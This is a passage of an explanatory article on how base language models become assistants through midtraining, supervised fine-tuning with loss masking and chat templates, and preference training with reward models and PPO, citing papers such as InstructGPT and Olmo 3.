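# Instruction tuning and chat fine-tuning: how a small amount of further training turns a language model into an assistant

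## Base models, assistants and the stages of training

Instruction tuning is a short period of further training that turns a language model from a program that continues text into one that answers requests. The model behind an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is first trained at length on web pages, books and code to predict the next piece of text. After that it can write fluently on almost any subject, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it again on instructions paired with good responses, usually laid out as conversations, and then on judgments of which responses are better. For years these later steps used only a tiny fraction of the computation used in the first. Researchers disagree about whether this means the model had already learned nearly everything it needed in the first step and the later ones merely bring it out, or that a little training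 can change a model a great deal.

### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words mostly take one token each, but other languages use more tokens per word. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, has 12 words and 27 tokens.

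Suppose the text so far is "So long and thanks for". In a toy example with only four possible tokens, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real vocabulary is much larger; Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used one of 50,257 tokens. The network first computes a score u for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

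p(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Assistants and other language models generate all their text by repeating these steps.

Pretraining, the long first training, sets the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) so as to make the probabilities good. The measure of "good" is the cross-entropy loss, which the chapter *Large Language Models* in an earlier draft of the same textbook gives, for a stretch of T tokens, as

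L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

Here wₜ₊₁ is the token that came next in the document. If the next word in the example is "all", that position adds −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, to the sum; if it is "that", the position adds about 2.53. After each batch of text, the training program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average. At every position the network receives the real text up to that point, even where its own prediction was wrong.

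The formula depends only on which token came next in the text, and includes no term for a user, a request or a correct answer.

### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a language model before any training on instructions or preferences. The best-known early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It wrote three more requests for stories instead of a story, including one about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods. InstructGPT, the same model after further training by OpenAI, began the story immediately, with a lost and exhausted frog looking for a time machine.

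The same comparison includes a question about the purpose of the list C in a code function. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, A to D, and did not answer. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate their point but did not select the outputs, and they note that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time. In a different kind of failure, an early GPT model given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" finished the sentence instead of translating it, writing that the small dog crossed the road.

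These outputs are reasonable as predictions. A line asking for a story about a frog is typical of a list of writing exercises, where the next line is another exercise. A question about a variable appears in programming tests, where answer options follow. This is an inference, since nobody can tell from GPT-3 which documents shaped a given output, but the four lettered options are hard to explain any other way. Training also favours such behaviour. If many of the pages that contain such a line continue with a second exercise, a model that puts all its probability on a story will have a higher loss than one that divides it between a story and another exercise.

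The request gives a model that predicts text no sign of what kind of document it belongs to. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes this problem in LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage shows that the answer must be a single final word, so a language model also gives probability to other valid continuations. GPT-3 got 76.2% right without examples, and 86.4% when the researchers recast the test as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones in front.

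The same reasoning explains why one can get an answer out of a base model by changing the layout of the prompt. If the prompt is "Q:", a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and then "A:", the most probable next token is "Charles", because the web is full of lists of frequently asked questions in which an answer follows "A:". Brown and colleagues measured the effect of adding solved examples to the prompt. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with a batch of them. On Natural Questions, the examples roughly doubled the score, from 14.6% to 29.9%. The parameters were identical in every case, so the base model already had a good deal of knowledge that it didn't use when given the question alone.

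The layout of a prompt controls a base model only loosely, however. Asked why one should eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 produced a further question and answer, and then another pair, about the flavour of the awakened mind. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* has a later example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model correctly supplied George W. Bush, but it did not stop there, as an answer should, and went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

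### The stages, in order

Developers now build an assistant in roughly five stages, and the names matter because people use several of them loosely.

*Pretraining* is the long training on next-token prediction described above. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers published the data and cost of every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) pretrained the larger, 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens.

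*Midtraining* keeps the same objective as pretraining but changes the data. *ReMiT* (2026) describes a move from general web text to a smaller, better selection with more code, science and worked reasoning, while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls quickly towards zero. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds the handling of long documents to midtraining's usual aims. Developers had used the term for some time, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) still found no standard definition and defined it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually of intermediate size. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens and was followed by a separate phase for long documents.

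*Supervised fine-tuning* comes next. The model trains to imitate example responses, with a next-token loss much like that of pretraining. *Preference training* uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Training makes responses like the better one more probable and responses like the worse one less probable. In the last stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics or programming, and a program rewards the attempts that pass an automatic check.

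Post-training covers everything from supervised fine-tuning onwards, and it can account for a tiny share of the training tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, *OLMoTrace* (2025) lists 4,575 billion tokens for pretraining, 34 billion for midtraining and 1.6 billion for all of post-training. But token counts are a poor guide to compute once a model trains on its own attempts.

The meaning of "reinforcement learning" depends on when a paper was written. In a paper from 2022 it generally means learning from human preferences, while in a recent one it often means learning from automatic checks. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used reinforcement learning for preference training: they trained a second model to predict which output people would prefer, and used its score as the reward. The order of the stages also varies. Ettinger and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly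 on their base model, with no supervised fine-tuning in between.

The other complication is that midtraining can include instruction data, which affects how to interpret the evidence across this field. In 2020, a base model's training data contained questions and answers only where they happened to occur on the web. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training, and the result still counts as a base model. If such a model becomes a good assistant after training on a few hundred examples, those examples may have contributed less than they appear to have. Outsiders can't check this for most models, because the developers release the parameters but not the pretraining or midtraining data. Ettinger and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing their data.

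### Instruction tuning and its neighbours

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of an instruction and a response, across many kinds of task. Before it, developers usually made a language model useful by fine-tuning it for one task. A developer who wanted to sort film reviews into positive and negative would collect thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled reviews and train the model on them. Translation would need a new dataset and another round of training. Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3 as a way to avoid collecting a dataset and fine-tuning for each new task.

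An instruction-tuned model should follow instructions for tasks that were absent from its training, so it has to be tested on such tasks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, point out that large instruction collections overlap heavily, and that one of them contains 25 separate datasets on whether one sentence follows from another. Holding back only one of these datasets would prove little, because the model would still train on the same task in the others. Researchers therefore hold back the whole family of related tasks.

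Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters. Solved examples in the prompt can improve its answers, as GPT-3's scores show, but the effect ends with the conversation. Instruction tuning changes the parameters themselves, so its effect carries over to later conversations. How far a good prompt can replace instruction tuning is still an open question.

Chat fine-tuning is instruction tuning on conversations. Each turn carries a marker showing whether the speaker is the system (standing instructions from the developer), the user or the assistant. The fixed pattern of these markers is called the chat template. Although the user sees an exchange between two parties, the model receives one long string containing the developer's instructions, the markers and the messages. It continues that string until it produces a special token that ends the response. A chat template works like the labels "Q:"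 and "A:", except that developers have trained the model on this particular layout until it dependably continues with an answer and then stops.

### Counting the compute

To compare the stages one needs a common measure of how much work each involves. The usual one is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a simple rule gives the number of them:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

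where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derive the six as follows. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters means going back through the network, at about twice that cost, which adds 4N.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives

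6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. For GPT-3, this work is at most about 1.4% of the rest by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, so leaving it out makes little difference. The omission would matter more with very long texts.

Researchers often express numbers this large in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3's training took about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. Brown and colleagues give 3,640, and the difference is due to rounding.

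Training is billed in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip on which nearly all this training runs. The amount of arithmetic done in that hour depends on the chip and on how well the software keeps it busy. The Olmo 3 team trained its 32-billion-parameter model at 1,960 tokens per second on each Nvidia H100 chip. By the 6ND rule, that is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, so one petaflop/s-day takes about 64 GPU-hours. At that rate, training GPT-3 would take around 230,000 GPU-hours and cost less than half a million dollars at the $2 an hour that the team assumes. This conversion is rough because GPT-3 is about five times the size of the Olmo model and would not run at quite the same efficiency.

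Real training runs also lose time. At full speed, Olmo 3 would have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours to train on 5.5 trillion tokens. The reported schedule of 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024 comes to about 977,000 GPU-hours, including crashes and restarts. Two correct estimates of training cost can therefore differ by a quarter, depending on whether they use the GPU-hours calculated at full speed or the GPU-hours billed.

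The rule also applies to supervised fine-tuning, with a much smaller D. Reinforcement learning needs an extra term because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them.

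## Supervised fine-tuning and its training examples

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first stage of training that turns a base model into an assistant. It works almost exactly like pretraining, but differs in its texts, which are requests followed by good responses, and in which tokens count toward the loss.

### The loss on the response

Take one training example with a prompt P and a response of n tokens, r₁ to rₙ. The loss is

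L = −(1/n) Σⱼ log p(rⱼ | P, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

The pretraining loss was −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ). Fine-tuning also uses the log probability of each token given everything before it, which for a response token includes the whole prompt. But it sums over only the response tokens instead of every token in the document, so it divides by the number of response tokens, n, instead of T.

In practice, programmers write both losses as one formula with a mask m, which is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that does not:

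L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) / Σₜ mₜ

If every mₜ is 1, this is the pretraining loss. The model still receives masked prompt tokens as input and uses them to predict the response. Training on the response also adjusts the parameters that processed the prompt. Masking only means that the model isn't trained to write such prompts itself.

With many examples, the sum runs over all of them. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard version, which divides by the total number of response tokens in the dataset. A response of 1,000 tokens then contributes a hundred times as many terms as a response of ten. To deal with uneven lengths, the developers of the Polish language model Bielik 11B v2 scaled the learning rate by the square root of the number of tokens in each batch, relative to a baseline, so that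 each instruction had a steadier influence (*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, 2025).

### One conversation in a chat template

Suppose a developer wants to train on a short exchange about the Brazilian state of Bahia. The chat template turns the exchange into a single string, and the mask covers most of that string.

| Pieces of the string, in order | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens the system's turn | no |
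| Answer in one sentence. | no |
| End-of-turn token | no |
| Marker that opens the user's turn | no |
| Which city is the capital of Bahia? | no |
| End-of-turn token | no |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | no |
| The capital of Bahia is Salvador. | yes |
| End-of-turn token | yes |

Meta's Llama 3.1 marks the start of the assistant's turn with a special token, the word "assistant" and another special token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes code that searches each example for this sequence and starts counting the loss right after it. The model doesn't need to learn to write the sequence because the surrounding software inserts it. In a longer conversation, all of the assistant's turns count toward the loss, but the user's turns do not.

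Templates have grown to handle tool use. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues put descriptions of available tools in the system turn. Tags in the assistant's turn mark tool calls, and the results come back under a separate environment role. The team also added special tokens for these tags to the vocabulary.

The last row of the table trains the model to stop. As an illustration, suppose the base model has just written a complete answer and gives the end-of-turn token a probability of only 0.02. The loss at that position is −ln 0.02, or 3.91. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss there falls to 0.11. The model used to run on 98 times in 100, as the Llama base model did after naming the president, and now it stops 90 times in 100. In a response of ten tokens, this change lowers the average loss by 0.38. The Bielik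 developers left both control tokens and the user's instructions out of the loss. A developer who masks template tokens has to be careful, because if the mask covers the token that ends the assistant's turn, the rest of the example does not train the model to stop.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on long worked solutions, then tested it on hard problems in mathematics and science. The share of its attempts that ended on their own within the 30,000-token limit rose from 24% after one pass through the training examples to about 89% after 32 passes. To end an attempt properly, the model has to bring its reasoning to a conclusion as well as produce the end token. An attempt that never ends gives no final answer, so it scores nothing even if the reasoning was good.

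### Should the prompt count too?

Leaving the prompt out of the loss is a convention that researchers have only recently tested carefully. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the usual reasons for it: an assistant has to write answers, not users' questions, and training on prompts can lead it to memorise them. OpenAI's fine-tuning service used to include prompt tokens in the loss at a default weight of 0.01, on the grounds that this could stabilise training when responses were short. It dropped the option in January 2024.

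Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested such prompt weights in 60 training runs, covering ten weights, two Llama models and three versions of the Alpaca dataset. They found no significant effect for the two versions in which responses were longer than prompts. For the version with short responses, performance rose and then fell as the prompt weight increased, peaking at a weight of about 0.24. The results fit OpenAI's explanation poorly, because small weights made the training loss less steady. Huerta-Enochian and Ko think the prompt tokens limit overfitting, in which the model fits its few response tokens too closely.

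The short-response data was unusual, though, because Huerta-Enochian and Ko made it by reversing examples with long answers, so that the model saw the answer and had to supply the instruction. Training on those prompts therefore meant training on the original long answers. That may be why scores on tests of long writing kept improving up to full weight, by around 20 percentage points, while scores on multiple-choice and short-answer tests changed by less than two.

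However, data with naturally long prompts shows a similar pattern. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted prompt and response equally in the loss and left out only the template tokens. This helped most when long instructions came with brief outputs, or when there were few examples. One of their measures was AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges whether an answer is better than one from an older OpenAI model. The win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8% on one set of 13,533 examples, but stayed at 33% on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 hand-picked examples with long responses. The models trained on both prompt and response had a higher loss on the training data and a lower one on new data, which is consistent with the idea that this method reduces overfitting.

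Chatterjee and colleagues then varied the weights of prompt and response separately in 525 models, using five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three datasets and 35 combinations of weights. The standard loss did not give the best average score in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, and the best weights beat it by 6.55% on average. However, the researchers chose the best weights on the same tests that they used to measure the gain. Picking the best of 35 settings this way would produce some gain even if the weights made no difference. The gains were also uneven, with six pairings improving by more than 10% and the other nine by less than 5%. Weighting prompt and response equally was best in only one pairing. Surprisingly, in many cases training on the prompts alone, with no responses, made a base model better at following instructions.

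*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports a single pair of runs on 30,000 synthetic examples, with an average score of 39.4 when the loss included the prompts and 38.7 when it did not. This evidence suggests that masking the prompt lowers scores only slightly with ordinary chat data and may lower them more when prompts are long, answers are short and examples are few.

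*PriFT* (2026) describes several newer methods that give each response token its own weight in the loss. DFT bases each token's weight on the probability the model already assigns to it, so very unlikely tokens have less influence on training. EAFT gives more weight to positions where the model is uncertain what comes next.

### A training run in 2022 and in 2025

In supervised fine-tuning, the program first formats every example with the chat template and masks it. It then adjusts the parameters once per batch, as in pretraining. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and developers commonly run several.

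For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with written responses. The learning rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its initial value. They trained the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, in batches of eight examples, which comes to about 26,000 weight updates.

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's supervised model for sixteen epochs, although its validation loss, measured on examples held back from training, began to rise after one. Developers normally stop when this happens because they conclude that the model is memorising its training data. Ouyang and colleagues continued because people's ratings of the outputs kept improving, as did the score from a reward model, which predicts those ratings. They used that score to choose the final version. For the models that later went through reinforcement learning, they used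 only two epochs of supervised fine-tuning and mixed in 10% pretraining text.

The two measures can disagree because validation loss depends on the probability the model gives to one particular response that somebody wrote, while human raters judge the response the model itself produces. There are many good ways to tell a story about a frog, and a model that strongly favors one of them will give the others a low probability. Its validation loss can then be high even if raters like its story.

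Kopiczko and colleagues found the same conflict in a recent model, with a much larger effect. They fixed the number of adjustments at 51,200 and varied how often the examples repeated. After a single pass over 51,200 worked solutions, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model averaged 17% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After 32 passes over 1,600 solutions, it averaged 39%. By then the model predicted every token of its training examples correctly, and its validation loss had risen substantially. The team had tuned the learning rate on the single-pass run, which should, if anything, have favoured that run. Part of the gain comes from models learning to finish their answers. Repetition also has a limit that depends on the model. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters did best at eight passes, with 29%, and had dropped to 12% by 128 passes.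 The team has no firm explanation for the advantage of repetition and calls it an open problem.

The supervised stage of Olmo 3 Instruct shows how such a run looks with far more data.

| | InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters (2022) | Olmo 3 Instruct, 7 billion parameters (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | GPT-3 base model | Olmo 3 after fine-tuning on reasoning |
| Examples | about 13,000 | 2,152,112 |
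| Epochs | 16 | 2 |
| Batch | 8 examples | about 1 million tokens |
| Peak learning rate | 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Ettinger and colleagues put the Olmo run at 3.4 billion tokens. To avoid wasting computation on padding, they packed several conversations into each sequence of 32,768 tokens. Their learning rate was 16 times InstructGPT's, but each adjustment averaged over many hundreds of examples instead of InstructGPT's eight, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

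The table's figure of 3.4 billion tokens for Olmo 3 Instruct covers only part of the model's training, because Instruct started from a version that had already trained on 45.4 billion tokens of worked reasoning, not from the base model. In a test with an intermediate version, this earlier training raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8, even though the finished Instruct model doesn't write out such reasoning.

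The mixture of examples is also broader than "instructions and answers" might suggest:

| Kind of example in the Olmo 3 Instruct mixture | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and other reasoning with checkable answers | 470,454 | 21.9% |
| Chat and precise instructions | 446,371 | 20.7% |
| Programming | 328,614 | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Use of tools | 227,579 | 10.6% |
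| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% |
| Multilingual | 99,987 | 4.6% |
| FLAN tasks | 89,981 | 4.2% |
| Tables and fixed answers | 5,069 | 0.2% |

### Public task collections

The FLAN examples in that mixture are a remnant of the oldest kind of instruction data. By 2021 researchers had spent years building labelled datasets for tasks such as translation, summarisation and question answering, and could easily convert them into instruction examples. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, a template adds a question to a film review, such as whether the reviewer enjoyed the film, and uses the existing label as the answer. Using several differently worded templates for each dataset keeps the model from depending on one phrasing.

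Google's FLAN and the collection used to train the T0 model both appeared in the autumn of 2021, each with 62 tasks and millions of examples. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, combined these and other sources into 1,836 tasks with about 15 million examples. They fine-tuned T5 language models of five sizes on random selections of 8, 25, 50 and more tasks, up to the full set, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was not part of the training. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised the MMLU score by roughly the same amount, and only the smallest model peaked before the full set. On tasks that were part of the training, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in larger models.

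This is good evidence that variety helps a model with unfamiliar tasks, but the number of tasks is a crude measure of variety. When Longpre and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on different collections, it scored 35.6 on MMLU with Super-Natural Instructions, which has about 1,600 tasks, 41.4 with the 2021 version of FLAN, which has 62, and 50.3 with the new collection. Some of the gain came from preparing the same data better. Without reversed examples, in which the model also has to produce a question from its answer, the score fell from 50.3 to 41.7. Mixing in prompts that contain solved examples also helped, even on tests whose prompts contained none.

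### Demonstrations written by people

Converted datasets are plentiful, but they contain the tasks that researchers knew how to grade. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead hired about 40 contractors to write the responses. Customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3 because it was bad at following them, so Ouyang and colleagues had the contractors make up the first prompts too. Some were arbitrary tasks, some came with several solved examples, and some followed uses that customers had described when they applied for access. Once a model had been trained on these early examples, customers began sending it real instructions, and the contractors wrote responses to those as well.

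To compare the two kinds of data, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0's collection, using about a million examples from each. They kept the version of each model that the reward model scored highest. People who compared outputs on customers' prompts preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, both plus or minus 4 points.

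These numbers overstate the effect of the written demonstrations, because InstructGPT had also gone through preference training. Against the version with only supervised fine-tuning, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%. About 13,000 written demonstrations therefore still beat roughly a million converted examples, with the same base model and no preference training for any of the models. The FLAN and T0 models did about as well as plain GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt.

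Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for this result. First, public datasets consist mostly of classification and question answering because these tasks are easy to grade, but they made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, they doubt that public datasets can match the variety of real requests. Both reasons concern how well the training examples match actual use. The test prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts, though from different customers, so the result doesn't show that written demonstrations are better for every purpose.

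The Olmo team's 2025 experiments support the same conclusion. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 100,000 mixed examples and then tried adding one kind of data at a time. Adding FLAN raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 29.5 to 35.0 and left the AlpacaEval score unchanged at 5.8. Adding conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats, raised the AlpacaEval score to 19.2 and changed the BIG-Bench Hard score by about one point. Other additions improved one skill but weakened another. For example, extra examples of precise instructions raised the score for following them from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered the programming score from 23.2 to 14.6. The team used a large mixture of data in the final model to address this problem.

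### Responses written by other models

Written demonstrations take a lot of human labor. Aya, a multilingual collection that Jurafsky and Martin describe, needed 3,000 volunteers to produce 204,000 examples. At the end of 2022, Wang and colleagues described a less laborious method in *Self-Instruct*. They prompted GPT-3 with a small set of example tasks to produce more of the same kind, with answers, until they had about 82,000 examples. A few months later, a Stanford group used the method to generate 52,000 examples with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then trained one of Meta's Llama models on them to create Alpaca.

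Alpaca is a small dataset. Huerta-Enochian and Ko counted 4.4 million tokens in it, with an average of 13 per instruction and 65 per response. Volunteers who cleaned it up found wrong answers, empty outputs, nonsensical instructions and requests for images, which a text model could not produce. Even so, developers still follow the pattern it set, training one model on another's output, but they now use better models as the source. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues replaced responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. To teach tool use, they recorded GPT-5 searching the web and GPT-4.1-mini looking up scientific papers. They also had language models invent another 200,000 entire interactions, including the users' requests and the tools' outputs.

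### What a model copies from a stronger one

Alpaca and its successors seemed to show that anyone could copy ChatGPT for very little money. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's outputs, mostly conversations that users had posted online. At first the results looked excellent, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

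Much of what the models copied from ChatGPT was style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the Llama base model also did so 13% of the time, and the copy with the most training did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% agreement between two separate answers from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The copies did not gain ChatGPT's knowledge, however. On Natural Questions, a factual test, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20, the copy 15 and ChatGPT 31. In one example, the copy explained the difference between two learning algorithms in a tidy list in which every point was wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise easily miss such errors.

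Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions with answers and trained on those alone, the same base model scored 27 on Natural Questions. Copying an ability therefore seems to depend on having examples that cover the task. But the scoring may exaggerate the difference. Natural Questions requires an exact match with a short answer, which a model trained to chat in full paragraphs will often miss even when its reply is correct. The 6,000 examples had answers of only a few words. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the chat-trained models' lower scores to a conflict between conversational training data and the tests. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, and warn that imitating answers that depend on knowledge the model lacks may train it to guess.

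More recent results only partly support this conclusion. Kopiczko and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model on mathematical solutions from two Qwen3 models. After 16 passes over 1,600 solutions, the trained model averaged 35.5% on AIME and GPQA when the solutions came from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and 20.8% when they came from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The better teacher produced the better student on benchmarks where a confident tone does not raise the score.

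Then the team sorted the larger model's solutions by whether the final answer was right, and trained on each group separately. After 16 passes, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 29.3% on GPQA and 40.0% on the 2024 AIME, while the one trained on right solutions scored 23.4% and 37.3%. The two scored about the same on the 2025 AIME. The model trained on wrong solutions can't have learned correct answers from them. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems and so contained more useful attempts, and they read the results as a sign that fine-tuning brings out abilities already in the base model. That is quite plausible for Olmo 3, whose midtraining data included written-out reasoning, but it may not hold for a base model without such data.

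These experiments make style and ability harder to separate than they were in 2023. Working through a problem step by step before answering is a way of writing that a model can learn from examples, just as it learns to write lists, but unlike lists, it leads to more correct answers. Factual knowledge still behaves much as Gudibande and colleagues described. In the Olmo team's trials, adding mathematics examples raised the score on a test of competition problems from 6.6 to 14.2. The MMLU score, which depends largely on knowledge, stayed between 49.9 and 53.4 whatever data the team added.

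## Preference training and reinforcement learning

Preference training adds a ranking of responses to the same question, usually responses the model itself has written. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't provide this ranking because its loss doesn't measure how good the model's own responses are.

### What imitation leaves out

OpenAI developed the method on a narrower task before using it for InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3 models to summarise Reddit posts. They point out that the supervised loss does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so it can penalise an invented fact no more than a different choice of synonym. The loss also trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones. Finally, in training the model always continues text written by someone else, but in use it has to continue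 its own text, including its mistakes.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives an example of the same problem. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Carefully selecting demonstrations helps, as long as someone can write enough good ones. Judging answers is easier than writing them because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, people can say which of two answers they prefer without knowing how to produce either.

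In the Reddit experiment, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, trained to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Training on comparisons therefore let the smaller model surpass the texts that the larger one imitated. Part of its advantage came from writing longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods, but after correcting for length, people still preferred the summaries of the model trained on comparisons to the posters' about 65% of the time.

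Demonstrations are still necessary when comparisons are available. In a later OpenAI paper, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), reinforcement learning on comparisons became more efficient than supervised learning on demonstrations only after the model had reached a certain quality. This fits the usual practice of training on demonstrations first, since a model learns very little from comparisons between useless answers.

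### From rankings to a reward model

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons.

The next step was to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number called the reward. Ouyang and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which normally scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that gives a single score for the whole response. They used a reward model of this size even to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, partly to save compute and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

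To connect rewards to people's choices, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The loss for a prompt x with K ranked responses is the average, over all its pairs, of

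−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the contractor preferred and y_l the other one.

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asks whether garlic helps with colds. The preferred answer is that it can help but may make you stink. The rejected answer is that garlic might be one of the best natural antibiotics and so should help. Suppose an untrained reward model scores the preferred answer 0.4 and the rejected one 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the model assigns the person's actual choice a probability of σ(−0.8) = 0.31, and the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. If training reverses the two scores, the probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37.

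The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted all the rewards so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. They also kept the pairs from each ranking in a single training step, because when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each response came up several times and the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

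The finished reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as a second contractor would have, but was still wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs.

### Training on the reward, with a penalty for drift

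The last step needed no new human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues took about 31,000 customer prompts, had the supervised model write a response to each, scored the responses with the reward model and adjusted the supervised model to earn higher scores. Ordinary gradient training can't do this directly, because a response is a sequence of sampled tokens and the reward does not change smoothly with them. They instead used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Another network estimates the expected reward. PPO raises the probability of tokens in responses that score above the estimate, lowers it for those that score below, and limits how much each update can change the model.

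The quantity to maximise is the average, over prompts x and the model's own responses y, of

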